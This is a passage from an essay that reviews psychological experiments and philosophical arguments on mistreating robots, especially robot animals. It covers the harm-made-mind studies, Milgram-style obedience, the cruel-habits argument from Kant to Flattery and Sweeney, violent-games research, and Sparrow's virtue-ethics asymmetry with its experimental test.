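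Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's form determines whether people give it moral consideration, while their moral outlook shapes how they reason about it. The evidence for the second claim is fairly thin. People who put more weight on care and fairness often wrote about what we might owe to robots in the future, if they became sentient or joined the family. The other, supposedly more traditional group wrote more about the decency of the people kicking the robots. But both groups worried about character, and one member of the traditional group asked whether somebody who bullies a machine would bully a child. About 40 per cent of the traditional group who had watched the two-legged robot or the humanoid supported some form of protection for robots. Viewers of the spider mostly rejected the idea whatever their outlook, and several pointed out that property law already covers robots.

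A much larger experiment supports the claim that form matters. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, gave 1,163 Americans written descriptions of pairs of artificial beings and asked which of the two it would be more wrong to harm. All 11 features that varied between the descriptions affected people's choices. A humanlike body had one of the largest effects, as did expressing emotions, recognising them in others, cooperating with people and acting on moral judgements. Ladak and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people think it worse to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-shaped one. This suggests that experiments on humanlike robots may overstate how much people would object to mistreating a robot cat. The choices show which act participants considered worse, but not whether they considered either act wrong, because they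 had to pick one being from each pair.

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) measured moral judgement more directly in *The morality of abusing a robot*. They showed participants 16 video clips of a human or a robot being abused, with varying levels of violence, and asked how acceptable the abuse was. They found no significant difference in perceived morality between the two, though this doesn't show that there is none. The result is surprising because few people would say that punching a robot wrongs it as much as punching a person does. It at least suggests that people don't judge abuse solely by how much the victim suffers.

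### Harm and the perception of pain

People tend to think a robot is more capable of feeling pain after reading about somebody hurting it on purpose. Ward and colleagues first reported this effect, which psychologists call the harm-made mind, in experiments with short written stories about a robot, a patient in a persistent vegetative state and a dead person. They argue that people think of a moral act as involving one party who acts and another who is helped or harmed, so when somebody seems to be doing wrong and there is no obvious victim, people imagine that the thing he attacks can suffer.

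Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the robot story with 429 people and then, with some changes, with another 677. About half of the participants read that the robot, George, could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear, and the rest read that he had no emotional abilities. In the first experiment, George's caretaker, Dr Richardson, either oiled his circuits regularly or kept stabbing a scalpel into his sensors because he envied George's creator. In the second, Richardson was the creator, and he harmed George because he was bored with maintaining him.

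Participants rated their agreement that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also rated Richardson's action from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right).

| Average rating | Richardson harms George | Richardson does not harm George |
|---|---|---|
| George can feel pain, experiment 1, with emotional abilities | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| George can feel pain, experiment 1, without emotional abilities | 2.09 | 1.84 |
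| George can feel pain, experiment 2, with emotional abilities | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| George can feel pain, experiment 2, without emotional abilities | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| Richardson's action is right, experiment 1 | 2.33 | 5.14 |
| Richardson's action is right, experiment 2 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Harm raised the pain ratings slightly, but every average stayed well below the midpoint of 4. So people who read about the stabbing were a little less sure that George felt nothing, but they did not come to believe he was in agony. Describing George as able to show emotions affected the pain ratings more than stabbing him did, but it had no significant effect on how wrong people thought the stabbing was. In both experiments, people judged the stabbing slightly more harshly if George could show emotions, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

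Harm had an even less clear effect on how much of a mind participants thought George had overall. They rated 18 other capacities, such as whether he could feel fear or make plans, and harm made no significant difference to the overall score. Wieringa and colleagues think two tendencies cancelled each other out. People who thought George more capable of pain also credited him with more of a mind. But among people who gave him similar pain ratings, those who had read about the stabbing credited him with less of a mind. The researchers suggest that these participants may have been playing down George's mind to make the harm seem more acceptable, as some meat-eaters do with animals. They admit this is speculative, because they varied the harm but not participants' belief that George could feel pain, so they can't be sure how one led to the other.

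Kindness can have a similar effect. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's housework robot had broken down. Those who imagined repairing it themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it to the next room. They were also more reluctant to throw it away, but not significantly more reluctant to hit it with a bat. Imagining that the relative repaired it had no such effect. All of these experiments used written stories, so the effects might be stronger, or absent, if people saw a robot cat in person.

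### When everybody obeyed

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants believed they were giving a student stronger and stronger electric shocks. The student was acting, but he seemed to be in pain and eventually begged them to stop. In 2005 Christoph Bartneck and three colleagues repeated one of these experiments with a robot as the student. As Horstmann and colleagues describe it, every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent in the corresponding experiment with a human. The participants still felt compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable throughout.

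In a later experiment, people were told to destroy a small robot with a hammer. Again everyone obeyed, and most giggled or laughed while they did it. The robot was a simple mechanical bug, and they had not spent 45 minutes dressing it up beforehand.

These participants' obedience does not show that they approved of what they were doing. Many of Milgram's participants obeyed although they thought they were hurting a man, and few people would take that as a sign of approval. An experimenter who insists on continuing can get people to do things that trouble them. The most likely explanation for the difference between 40 and 100 per cent is that people believed the man was in pain and knew the robot was not. If so, their beliefs affected what they did far more than their distress did.

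People are more willing to spare a robot if they have a free choice. Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people, most of them students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch Nao off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao protested that it was scared and begged them not to. Of the 43 people who heard the protest, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off took an average of 10 seconds after a protest and 4.69 seconds without one.

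Some of those who left Nao on said they felt sorry for it or that it did not want to be switched off, but others were curious about what it would do next or worried about pressing the wrong button. About 70 per cent of those who heard Nao beg switched it off anyway, although a robot that can plead in words should arouse more sympathy than a robot cat that can only yowl.

### What the reactions are evidence of

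Distress at the sight of a kicked robot may be a misfire, like the terror a person may feel on a glass floor at the top of a tower even though she knows it will hold. The sight of the drop causes her fear, which is no evidence that the glass is about to break. Horstmann and colleagues draw on a theory by Reeves and Nass, who argue that for thousands of years only humans showed rich social behaviour, so the brain learned to respond to its signs without checking whether they were genuine. Pleo's whimper produces the same response, although no one is in pain.

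The experiments give good reason to think that people's reactions are poor evidence of what a robot feels. Reading a story about a Hexbug, such as that it likes red, made people hesitate longer before hitting it, though whether they have read such a story can't affect whether hitting it is wrong. Reading that Richardson had stabbed George with a scalpel made people think the robot more capable of pain, though being stabbed doesn't give a robot new capacities. People's reactions could also lead them to overlook real suffering. If a machine that could suffer looked like a filing cabinet, many people would probably feel nothing when somebody kicked it.

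But the moral judgements are harder to explain as a misfire. Wieringa's participants generally denied that George could feel pain, and they still thought it wrong to stab him. If they had condemned Richardson because they mistook George for a suffering victim, they should have condemned him much more strongly when George could show fear, and they didn't. A defender of the misfire view could reply that people feel distressed, look for a reason, and blame the man's character because they know they can't appeal to the robot's pain. This may well be true of some people. The viewer who felt hurt by the spider video had no explanation, and others in the same position may have made one up.

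People may instead be responding to something real about the act, such as the motive behind it. Richardson's envy is real even if George feels no pain, and people who kick a robot to watch it fall really do laugh. This view fits PETA's remark about the Spot video that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate. It would also explain why the people who thought the spider was part of a test were so calm.

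The existing results don't show what people object to about the act. In the first George experiment, Richardson damaged somebody else's creation. In the second, he had made George himself and people still judged the stabbing wrong, so harm to another person's work can't fully explain their judgment. They may have been objecting to cruelty, or just to the waste of a sophisticated machine. The second story also emphasised that Richardson knew he was harming George, which may have led people to see George as a victim.

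A better experiment would show two groups the same man kicking a robot, then tell one group that he was testing its balance and the other that he enjoyed watching it stagger. Both groups should be about equally angry if people are reacting to the stagger, but the group told about the test should be much calmer if people are reacting to the cruelty. Neither Wieringa's team nor Yang's made this comparison.

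Even a clear result would not settle whether the act is wrong. People might correctly notice that a man enjoys a robot's display of pain, and still be mistaken in thinking it wrong to enjoy it. Showing that they are right requires a reason, such as that the man will go on to hurt real animals, or that this is a bad thing to enjoy whatever he does next. But the experiments do undermine one way of dismissing the objection, the claim that people only mind because they think the robot can feel. Wieringa's participants mostly rejected that belief, as did everyone at Darling's workshop when she asked them afterwards.

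## Does cruelty to robot animals lead to cruelty to real ones?

Tormenting a robot dog may lead a person to torment real dogs or people. If it does, that is a reason to condemn it even though the robot feels nothing. This cruel-habits argument is usually traced to Immanuel Kant, who was writing about living dogs. It depends on a causal claim that sounds obvious but could be false.

### From Kant's dog to Darling's robots

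In his lectures on ethics, Kant discussed a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant thought the man breaks no duty to the dog, because it is not rational, but damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show to other people. He concluded that people who do not want to stifle their human feelings must practise kindness to animals, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

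The philosopher Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, explains how this hardening might work. People see that animals feel pain as humans do, and the habits they form in treating one affect how they treat the other. Someone who regularly kicks stray dogs has to ignore their yelps, and this may weaken his aversion to causing pain. Suffering may then bother him less, including when the victim is human, even if he never comes to enjoy it.

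Kate Darling applied this reasoning to robots in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012). She asked whether people's tendency to project emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, similar to the laws against animal abuse. She argued that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane, and that the same goes for people who mistreat companion robots. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, points out that Darling also appealed to the abuse-reporting laws of many American states, which reflect how often animal abuse and child abuse occur together.

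Another of her reasons concerns children. Gizmodo's account of the proposal suggests that, as children find it harder to tell live pets from lifelike robots, adults may want to teach them to be considerate towards both. Parents can do this at home but can't control what happens elsewhere. A child might, for example, be traumatised by watching older children "torture" a toy like the one she loves. Her distress would be a concern even if nobody became crueller.

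When asked what cruelty to robots does to us, Darling told the MIT Alumni Association, "We don't know the answer", but said that people who got used to it might become crueller.

### The argument in numbered steps

Flattery sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If people regularly mistreat robots that look and behave like sentient beings, they become more likely to mistreat humans. (This is the empirical premise.)
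2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to mistreat humans.
3. So people ought to avoid mistreating such robots.

Few people would reject the moral premise, at least as a rule with exceptions, so most of the dispute is about the empirical one. Flattery's version mentions only humans, but for robot cats and dogs it makes sense to add real animals to both premises. Anyone who thinks dogs have moral status can count kicking a dog as a harm in its own right, though Kant could not have added animals in quite the same way. The argument then depends only on a short step from cruelty to robot dogs to cruelty to real ones.

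The conclusion is also broader than the premises support, because the empirical premise is about people who *regularly* mistreat robots, while the conclusion covers any mistreatment. An engineer who kicks Spot once to test its balance, or a child who throws a Furby down the stairs once, has hardly formed a habit. Strictly, the argument supports a duty not to make a practice of mistreating lifelike robots. It would condemn a single act only if that act made the next one more likely.

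### Animals suffer and robots do not

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) reject the comparison between robots and animals because animals suffer and robots do not, a difference they consider fundamental. They accept some similarities, and ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals* lists several: people can become attached to both, train both, and be helped or injured by both. Johnson and Verdicchio are mainly concerned with humanoid robots, but their reason applies equally to a robot cat.

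This difference matters a great deal to whether a robot has moral status. Flattery replies that it does not affect the cruel-habits argument, because Kant never said that the dog's pain gives it a claim on anyone. The pain matters in Kant's account because the man perceives it and hardens himself against it. People who watch Pleo squirm and whimper also perceive something like pain, and many have to overcome reluctance before they can hurt the toy.

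Sweeney makes a better objection, which is that people believe a dog yelps because it is in pain but don't believe the same of a robot. A child who sees her parents hit a laptop when it crashes does not conclude that hitting people is acceptable. She would draw that conclusion from how they treat a robot only if she thought robots were like people or animals in at least some respects.

Sweeney thinks a social robot is more like a character in a film. Her view, which she calls fictional dualism, is that the robot is a mechanical object and people project an imaginary character with a mental life onto it. Film audiences can be devastated by a character's death and laugh about their tears minutes later, because they know the suffering was not real. She expects distress over a damaged robot to fade in the same way.

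Flattery answers that people's moral reactions are not very sensitive to their beliefs. The reactions to Spot, Pleo and the Hexbug all support this, since people were uncomfortable about harming things they knew were machines. He adds that soldiers have wanted the army to repair their damaged robots rather than give them new ones. If a robot's behaviour can arouse pity whatever people believe, they may gradually lose that pity by repeatedly ignoring it.

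The experiments support only half of this reply. They show that people pity robots they believe feel nothing, but not that ignoring this pity makes people feel less for living things. Beliefs also seem to have a large effect on what people do, since participants in Milgram-style experiments were far more willing to shock a robot than a man. People may be able to ignore a robot's whimper and still respond fully to a dog's. Vets do something similar when they get used to animals crying out during treatment, and few people think this makes them cruel.

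Another point in Flattery's favour is that people often act without time to think. A man who has spent months kicking a robot cat out of the way may come home in a temper and kick a real one without stopping to consider whether it is sentient. So the empirical premise seems more plausible for impulsive acts than for planned cruelty.

Robert Sparrow, writing about sexual violence against humanlike robots, argued that violence against a robot can encourage real violence only if it represents real violence. By this standard, kicking Spot in a laboratory might be harmless, while beating a robot spaniel and calling it a bad dog would not be. Flattery objects that people react morally to robots even when it seems implausible that they are thinking of a living being. This may be true, but Sparrow's principle is about what leads to later violence, and people's reactions at the time don't show whether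 violence will follow.

### Children and real animals

Coghlan and colleagues reply to the sceptics by concentrating on robot animals. In an article for The Conversation (2019), they accept that robots feel nothing and that there is no conclusive evidence that violent films and games lead to violence. But they think the way people treat robots could affect their character even if they never believe that robots have feelings.

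They ask us to imagine a robot that cannot talk but, when attacked, struggles, staggers, tries to escape and turns to other people for help. Such a robot might arouse pity or cruelty more strongly than a fictional character does. This is a reasonable challenge to Sweeney's comparison with the cinema, because a film audience only watches, while someone who beats a robot dog chooses each blow, sees its effect and decides whether to continue.

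Coghlan and colleagues think sentient animals and young children are especially at risk. Sentient animals have little legal protection, so they may suffer most if people become more callous. Young children's characters are still forming, so they may be the most affected by how they treat robots. Coghlan and colleagues mention a study in which some children verbally abused, kicked and punched a service robot in a shopping mall when their parents were not around. This shows that some children want to hurt robots, but not that hurting robots changes their character.

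Carry-over is also easier to imagine with robot animals than with humanoid robots. A four-year-old who pulls a robot cat's tail is practising the same movement she would use on a live cat, often in the same room. A child who hits a humanoid robot will soon meet other children who hit back or tell a teacher, whereas a cat can only scratch or run away. A child who thinks the robot is alive or can feel has even more reason to apply what she learns from it to real pets.

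If cruelty to robots carries over to animals, kindness might too. A child who learns to stroke a robot cat gently could become gentler with real ones. Darling has explored a related possibility, that empathy for machines could help animals by making it harder for people to ignore that their treatment of animals conflicts with their stated values. Claims that kindness carries over should meet the same standard of evidence as claims that cruelty does.

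### Nobody seems to have tested it

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who mistreat robot animals become crueller to real ones. Flattery knows of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. Research on robot abuse mostly measures immediate reactions. Yang and colleagues, for instance, questioned people after a short video, which cannot show how anyone would later treat a real dog.

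Researchers could study the question directly by asking one group of adults to handle a robot dog roughly every day for several weeks and another group to look after it, then comparing how patiently each group treated a real dog with a trainer present. But nobody could ethically let participants hurt the real dog, so the experiment would have to measure impatience, and a slight loss of patience would be weak evidence of cruelty. In *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), John Danaher also expects good evidence to be very hard to get, and warns that the way people treat robots could be unlike anything else.

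The closest thing to a test of carry-over is a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues, cited by Sweeney, which suggests that conversational techniques children practise with artificial agents do not carry over into their general conversations with people. This counts a little against the claim that cruelty to robot animals leads to cruelty to real ones, since children seem able to treat artificial agents and people differently. But ways of talking are very different from cruelty, and other people quickly let a child know when she speaks to them oddly, which may be why these habits do not carry over.

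Most of the remaining evidence is about how people treat animals. Flattery finds significant support for a link between violence towards animals and violence towards humans, and thinks this evidence is more relevant to robots than research on games, because robots, like animals, have bodies. But researchers have not established that one kind of violence causes the other. Sweeney notes that some people may be aggressive towards anything alive. A man who lacks empathy might hurt both his dog and his children, and would have hurt the children even if he had never owned a dog.

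This weakens Darling's use of the reporting laws. A correlation is enough to justify reporting, because an official who finds a beaten dog has good reason to check on the children in the house whether or not the beatings made anyone crueller. But a ban meant to prevent later violence only works if abusing robots helps cause that violence. If tormenting robot dogs is only a sign of an existing lack of empathy, stopping it would not reduce the danger. Flattery replies that continued abuse could entrench the underlying trait. That is possible, but it is another causal claim that needs its own evidence.

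According to Danaher, Johnson and Verdicchio counter that farmers and abattoir workers regularly use a sort of violence on animals without becoming violent towards people. Whether this is true of slaughter workers is disputed. Even if it is, these workers kill for a purpose and need not enjoy it, so they are more like the engineer who kicks Spot than the man who holds Pleo by the tail to hear it cry. The example is therefore somewhat reassuring about testing robots, but much less so about tormenting them.

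### Violent games

The dispute over violent video games is older than the one over robots and has produced far more research. Players who cause screaming and bloodshed on a screen resemble people who mistreat robots in one important way, because both know that nobody is in pain.

Flattery quotes a 2020 American Psychological Association resolution based on a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies. The resolution reports an association between violent games and more aggressive behaviour, feelings and thoughts, as well as less empathy and less helpful behaviour. He accepts that studies have not established that games cause real-world violence, and that some find no link even with aggression. But he argues that the association makes a link with violence somewhat more likely. He adds that the experiment that could settle the matter would give players the equipment and opportunity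 to assault real people, and no ethics board would approve it.

The research on games gives some support to the idea that simulated violence affects people, but we can't use it to estimate how much a month of kicking a robot cat would change anyone. Even a real association can be very small, and hostile thoughts or an unfriendly act are much less serious than assault.

Sweeney interprets the research more favourably to games. She says newspapers and politicians blamed first-person shooters for American school shootings and paid less attention to the depression and isolation of many of the killers. She also cites a review of studies that found that adolescents who play computer games, including the most violent ones, tend to be closer to their families, like school more and have better mental health. She suggests that games may therefore aid healthy development. But as she herself warns when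 discussing animal abuse, correlation is not causation. Teenagers from happy homes may simply have more time and money for games.

A robot also differs from a character on a screen in ways that could make cruelty more likely to carry over to real animals. Flattery cites an experiment by Seo and colleagues, who found that people felt more empathy for a robot that seemed afraid of losing its memory when it was physically present than when it was on a screen. Mistreating a robot also involves more realistic movements. The philosopher Marcus Schulzke defended shooting games by comparing them to Guitar Hero, in which players press buttons on a plastic guitar and learn nothing about playing a real one. Sweeney admits that this defence works less well for robots, because kicking a robot is much like kicking a living thing.

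Sweeney replies that fighting a robot still feels different because it has no soft flesh, sweat or warmth. She thinks it is more like fighting a standard lamp. This may be true of Spot, but it is less true of a toy cat with soft fur, and manufacturers are trying to make robot pets pleasant to touch. More importantly, she argues that most people find it emotionally very hard to hurt a living being, and that destroying robots does nothing to overcome this reluctance. Nobody has shown whether she is right.

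### Could robots be a harmless outlet?

Mistreating robots might instead reduce cruelty to real animals. Sweeney suggests that people could use robots to let off steam safely, as she thinks they may do in violent games and contact sports, or to learn about their own aggression. Some people may just find mistreating robots funny. She mentions children who make the hero of a skateboarding game crash into walls on purpose, which might show violent tendencies or only a love of slapstick. Darling has also wondered whether people could use robots therapeutically to manage their behaviour.

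Sweeney suggests that beating a robot animal might make a person less likely to beat a real one, but offers no data on robots. For this to be true, a man who beats his robot dog after a bad day would have to be less likely to beat a real dog than if he had gone for a walk instead. He might equally learn to deal with every bad day by beating something, and turn to a real dog when the robot is out of charge. The effect could also vary between people. An angry adult might calm down while a small child picked up a bad habit, and an experiment that averaged their results could find no effect.

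The evidence supports neither hypothesis well, so it would be a mistake to pick the one that sounds more natural. The outlet hypothesis is awkward for anyone who relies on the cruel-habits argument alone. If tormenting robot dogs turned out to protect real ones, that argument would give people a reason to supply violent men with robot dogs.

### A reason not to build such robots

Flattery defends the argument against its critics but finds an unexpected difficulty in it. Suppose that mistreating lifelike robots does make people crueller, and that legislators respond by giving the robots rights. The law would then protect the machines that created the danger, when companies could have avoided it by not making them. Kant could not have considered that option for dogs, which already existed.

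So Flattery thinks supporters of the argument should accept a design principle, "Minimize Sentient Appearance". Designers should avoid making robots seem sentient as far as they can, unless they have a good reason. He prefers this to robot rights because it would reduce the risk more effectively and avoid a contentious change in the law. On the other side of the debate, Johnson and Verdicchio say that even if cruelty to humanlike robots made people crueller, society could restrict the design of robots instead of giving them rights.

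A label or a transparent panel showing the circuits would correct false beliefs, but that would not be enough, because on Flattery's view people react to lifelike behaviour even when their beliefs are correct. The principle doesn't cover every object that somebody might treat as a pet. He mentions people who have grown fond of Roombas and even rocks, but he is concerned with robots whose appearance of feeling triggers an involuntary reaction.

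The principle would be easier to apply to some robot animals than others. Pleo's makers could easily remove its whimper. Spot's stagger is harder to remove, because the robot has to move its legs quickly to stay upright. The makers of Paro and the Joy for All cat could appeal to Flattery's exception for robots that need some lifelike features for health care. Removing signs of distress might also do harm. If a toy cat purrs however hard a child squeezes it, she could learn that cats don't mind, whereas a toy that pulls away might teach her to be gentle. This would again need testing.

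### Would a ban be justified?

The law already forbids people to smash a neighbour's AIBO. Flattery points out that a law based on the cruel-habits argument would go further and forbid them to smash their own. Laws against animal abuse similarly forbid owners to torture their own dogs, but those laws also protect the dogs. A law about robots would have to be justified entirely by its benefits to others, so its supporters would need much better evidence of those benefits.

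Susan Anderson, a writer on machine ethics whom Flattery quotes, thinks ethical laws must require respectful treatment of things without moral standing "if there is any chance" that mistreating them would lead people to treat other humans worse. This standard is too low, because almost anything might make people behave worse. Flattery recognises that the same reasoning could lead to a ban on having more than a couple of drinks or on working in a stressful job. He thinks the argument could still justify some protection for the most lifelike robots, but leaves open how far the law should enforce morality.

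Sweeney starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that a society may restrict its members' freedom only to prevent harm to others. Disgust alone does not justify a restriction, and she notes that liberal societies allow tattoos that many people dislike. She also worries that legal rights for robots would hold back their use in dementia care. Onlookers' distress could justify some limits on public behavior, as it does with shouting obscenities near children, but Sweeney points out that millions of people, including children, watch boxers injure each other on television. This distress also gives no reason to ban what an owner does alone in his garage.

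I think Sweeney is right about a general ban. To justify one, researchers would have to show that mistreating robots causes substantial cruelty to people or animals, and that milder measures would not prevent it. So far they have a plausible mechanism, a disputed comparison with games and a correlation from animal abuse. A ban would also interfere with what people do with their own belongings at home, and it would need exceptions for engineers, repairers and anyone who was only playing. Even Coghlan and colleagues say that laws against cruelty to robots are perhaps excessive in a liberal society, and they recommend monitoring the influence of robots instead. Kant's theory does not clearly support a ban either. Flattery notes that Kant would treat any duty here as imperfect, which leaves people some latitude in how and when they fulfil it.

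Weak evidence can still justify less drastic measures. A parent who tells a child not to hit the robot cat loses almost nothing if the warning proves unnecessary. Sweeney accepts this kind of disapproval. She says it is legal to teach a child to destroy all her teddy bears in a series of sacrificial ceremonies, but it isn't good parenting.

The Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles, states that new technologies should not encourage cruelty towards robots that look and act like humans or animals. It, too, stops short of forbidding owners to mistreat their robots. Selling a robot puppy that awarded points for each kick and screamed louder as the score rose would clearly violate the principle, but selling an ordinary AIBO would not, even if one buyer beat it. The evidence seems to justify a rule about this strict and no stricter,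 since manufacturers can easily avoid rewarding cruelty and nobody loses much if they do.

The clause does not settle whether the buyer who beats his AIBO does anything wrong. Under the cruel-habits argument, he does wrong only if the beatings make him more likely to hurt a person or a real animal, and he might live alone, never meet an animal and die before he could harm anyone. People who still object need a reason that does not depend on the consequences, such as Sparrow's view that the cruelty itself reveals a vice.

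## Can mistreating a robot be wrong because of what it shows about the person?

Suppose a man beats his own robot dog in a locked garage, enjoys it, and never treats a person or a real animal any worse afterwards. Sparrow's character argument is that the man is still open to moral criticism, because the beating expresses cruelty, and cruelty is a vice even when nobody suffers from it.

Sparrow wants an argument against tormenting robots that does not depend on the dispute over violent games. He thinks neither side in that dispute is likely to persuade the other, so an argument that relied on it would convince only people who already agreed.

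### The bat and the two butlers

Sparrow's main example is an enraged man who "kills" his lifelike robot dog with a baseball bat. In another, a man owns two robot butlers, one black and one white. He speaks politely to the white one but orders the black one around, swears at it and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people will find this racist and wrong.

The butler case is clearer. If the two machines differ only in colour, the obvious explanation for the man's behaviour is his attitude to black people. The robot dog case has no such comparison. The man with the bat may hate dogs, or he may be furious about his job and not thinking about dogs at all.

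Sparrow uses virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, to explain what is wrong in these cases. Virtue ethicists ask which traits a person should cultivate, such as kindness and courage, and which she should try to lose, such as cruelty. They judge an act by the trait it comes from and by whether a virtuous person would do it, while utilitarians judge it by its results and Kantians by whether it breaks a duty. In Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, Sparrow phrases the virtue ethicist's question as "What sort of person would do that?"

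Virtue ethics can apply to robots because traits include feelings and fantasies as well as actions. A kind person is happy to hear that somebody else has been kind, and wants to help even when she can't. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cruelty consists partly in taking pleasure in suffering, including suffering that is only imagined or acted out.
2. A man who "tortures" a robot dog for fun takes pleasure in acted-out suffering.
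3. So he is being cruel, although he knows that the robot feels nothing.
4. People therefore have a reason to criticise what he does.

Sparrow sometimes writes that the act *reveals* a cruel character and sometimes that the act is itself vicious. These are different claims. If beating a robot only reveals cruelty, we need evidence that it does so reliably. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait et al., 2018) provides a little evidence of this kind. The correlation it reports is the right sort of evidence, but it concerns what people say to robots, not whether they hit them.

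A symptom of cruelty also isn't wrong in itself. If beating the robot were only a sign of cruelty, the man would be just as bad on days when he didn't beat it. So Sparrow's view depends on the claim that enjoying the robot's display of pain is itself part of being cruel, and most objections to his view are objections to that claim.

### Why kindness to a robot isn't kindness

Sparrow then considers an owner who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and talks to it in a kind voice. He feels no inclination to admire her. This puzzles him because if people can be cruel to a robot, it seems they should also be able to be kind to one. He offers two explanations for the difference.

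The first is that people are generally quicker to condemn vice than to praise virtue, and have good reason to be. There are more ways to be bad than good, just as there are more ways to be ill than healthy, so apparent virtue is more likely to be fake than apparent vice. Overlooking vice also does more harm than overlooking virtue, because a cruel person whom nobody notices can carry on being cruel, while a kind person will probably stay kind without praise.

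This difference shows up in failed attempts. Sparrow says we judge attempted murder to be nearly as bad as murder, even if the attempt was hopelessly incompetent. But we give someone much less credit for trying to help in a way that could never have worked than for succeeding, and we may doubt that he cared. Cruelty never hurts a robot and kindness never benefits it, but on Sparrow's view this reduces the credit for kindness more than the blame for cruelty.

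Beating a robot is more like beating an effigy than attempting murder. A man who shoots a pillow because he thinks it is his sleeping enemy has attempted murder, but the man with the bat knows that he is hitting a robot, so he isn't trying to hurt anything. In his Monash Lens article, Sparrow asks the reader to imagine finding an ex gleefully laughing while beating a robot made to look like the reader. The ex doesn't think the beating hurts anyone, but the laughter still shows something about how the ex feels. This supports Sparrow's view that people can be vicious towards a robot, but because of the attitude they express rather than any attempt to do harm.

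Sparrow wants to show that kindness to robots isn't a virtue at all, but he admits that his first explanation shows only that it deserves less praise. His second explanation relies on Aristotle's view that nobody can have any virtue without practical wisdom, which means understanding what a good life involves and how to act on that understanding in a particular situation. Such wisdom requires some knowledge of how the world works. Kindness aims to improve the welfare of people and perhaps other sentient creatures, and a wise person knows that patting a machine does nothing for anyone's welfare. Cruelty doesn't require practical wisdom, so a person who mistreats a robot can still be cruel.

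Sparrow makes an allowance for spontaneous feelings. A woman who winces when somebody kicks a robot dog may do so out of concern for real dogs, which would be evidence of a kind disposition. He finds it much harder to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real ones.

Sparrow also makes one exception to the asymmetry. Suppose a driver sees what looks like an injured dog by the road at night, stops in the rain and wraps it in her coat, and then feels motors under the fur. If her mistake was reasonable, she showed no lack of practical wisdom, and Sparrow thinks her kindness might be genuine. He says "might" because one could also hold that practical wisdom depends on the facts, whatever the person had reason to believe. That seems too harsh, because the driver would then get credit for kindness only if the dog happened to be real. Sparrow thinks the exception will rarely apply,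 since nobody yet knows how to build a robot that people could reasonably mistake for an animal for more than a moment in ordinary circumstances.

### Can people practise kindness on robots?

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that vice requires knowledge too. Someone who deliberately does wrong has to know enough about his target to harm it, and enough about what is good to know he is doing wrong. This is partly true, since a man who torments Pleo has to know that holding it by the tail makes it cry. But he can know all this and still be wrong about what is worth caring about, so he doesn't need the kind of wisdom Sparrow says virtue requires.

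Coeckelbergh also compares kindness to a robot with a pilot's training in a flight simulator. The pilot acquires real skills even though nothing is at stake. Similarly, a person could practise on a robot in order to be kind to people later. Sparrow can accept that this practice could make someone kind, because he denies only that the practice is itself kindness. In the same way, a pilot can learn from a simulator without actually flying.

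A more difficult objection is that Sparrow makes kindness, but not cruelty, depend on whether the robot has needs. Coeckelbergh points out that virtue ethics was attractive partly because it let people judge how someone treats a robot without asking what the robot is like inside. Sparrow brings that question back when he says that kindness requires a recipient who can benefit from it. If kindness aims at real welfare, it is natural to think that cruelty aims at real suffering, and that a man who settles for a recorded whimper is only playing at cruelty. Sparrow would answer that the man's pleasure is real, but the tenderness of an owner who pats her robot is real too. Sparrow needs to explain why a feeling is enough for cruelty but not for kindness, and practical wisdom explains only why it isn't enough for kindness.

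Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, reject the asymmetry. They agree with Sparrow that mistreating a robot reveals a moral defect, and add that it also reinforces the defect and sets a bad example. They think treating a robot with care can cultivate virtues in much the same way. In their view, a social robot differs from a car because it seems to recognise and respond to its user, so people bring to it the habits they use with other people.

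Before Sparrow published his asymmetry, Cappuccio and colleagues considered a similar point, that a person with even a little practical wisdom can tell a robot from a sentient being and so has no reason to treat the robot with consideration. They answer that character consists largely of habits and feelings that operate before reflection. On their view, practical wisdom works together with compassion and is not a separate calculation that can switch it off. A woman who trains herself to feel nothing when a robot dog whimpers may damage her empathy.

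This may be a good reason not to suppress one's tenderness towards a robot, but it relies on another causal claim about how habits spread, and Cappuccio and colleagues acknowledge that systematic long-term studies are lacking. It also doesn't show that patting a robot is admirable, since the person may only be maintaining a useful disposition.

### A test of the asymmetry

Sparrow wrote that he had not had the chance to run a formal experiment on how many people share his intuitions, though audiences at his talks often seemed to. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran what they describe as the first such experiment, with 146 American adults. They wrote 40 short stories about people's behaviour towards robots, at ten levels from very bad to very good. In one of the worst, Paul yells at his robot assistant, knocks it down and kicks it out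 into the rain. In one of the better ones, Zoe goes back to free a robot from a fire. Each participant read four stories at a single level, then rated each person's character and behaviour.

Participants praised good behaviour about as much as they condemned bad behaviour. Most average virtue scores were between 2 and 4 out of 10 for the worst stories and between 7 and 9 for the best. Wang and colleagues conclude that the experiment did not support Sparrow's asymmetry.

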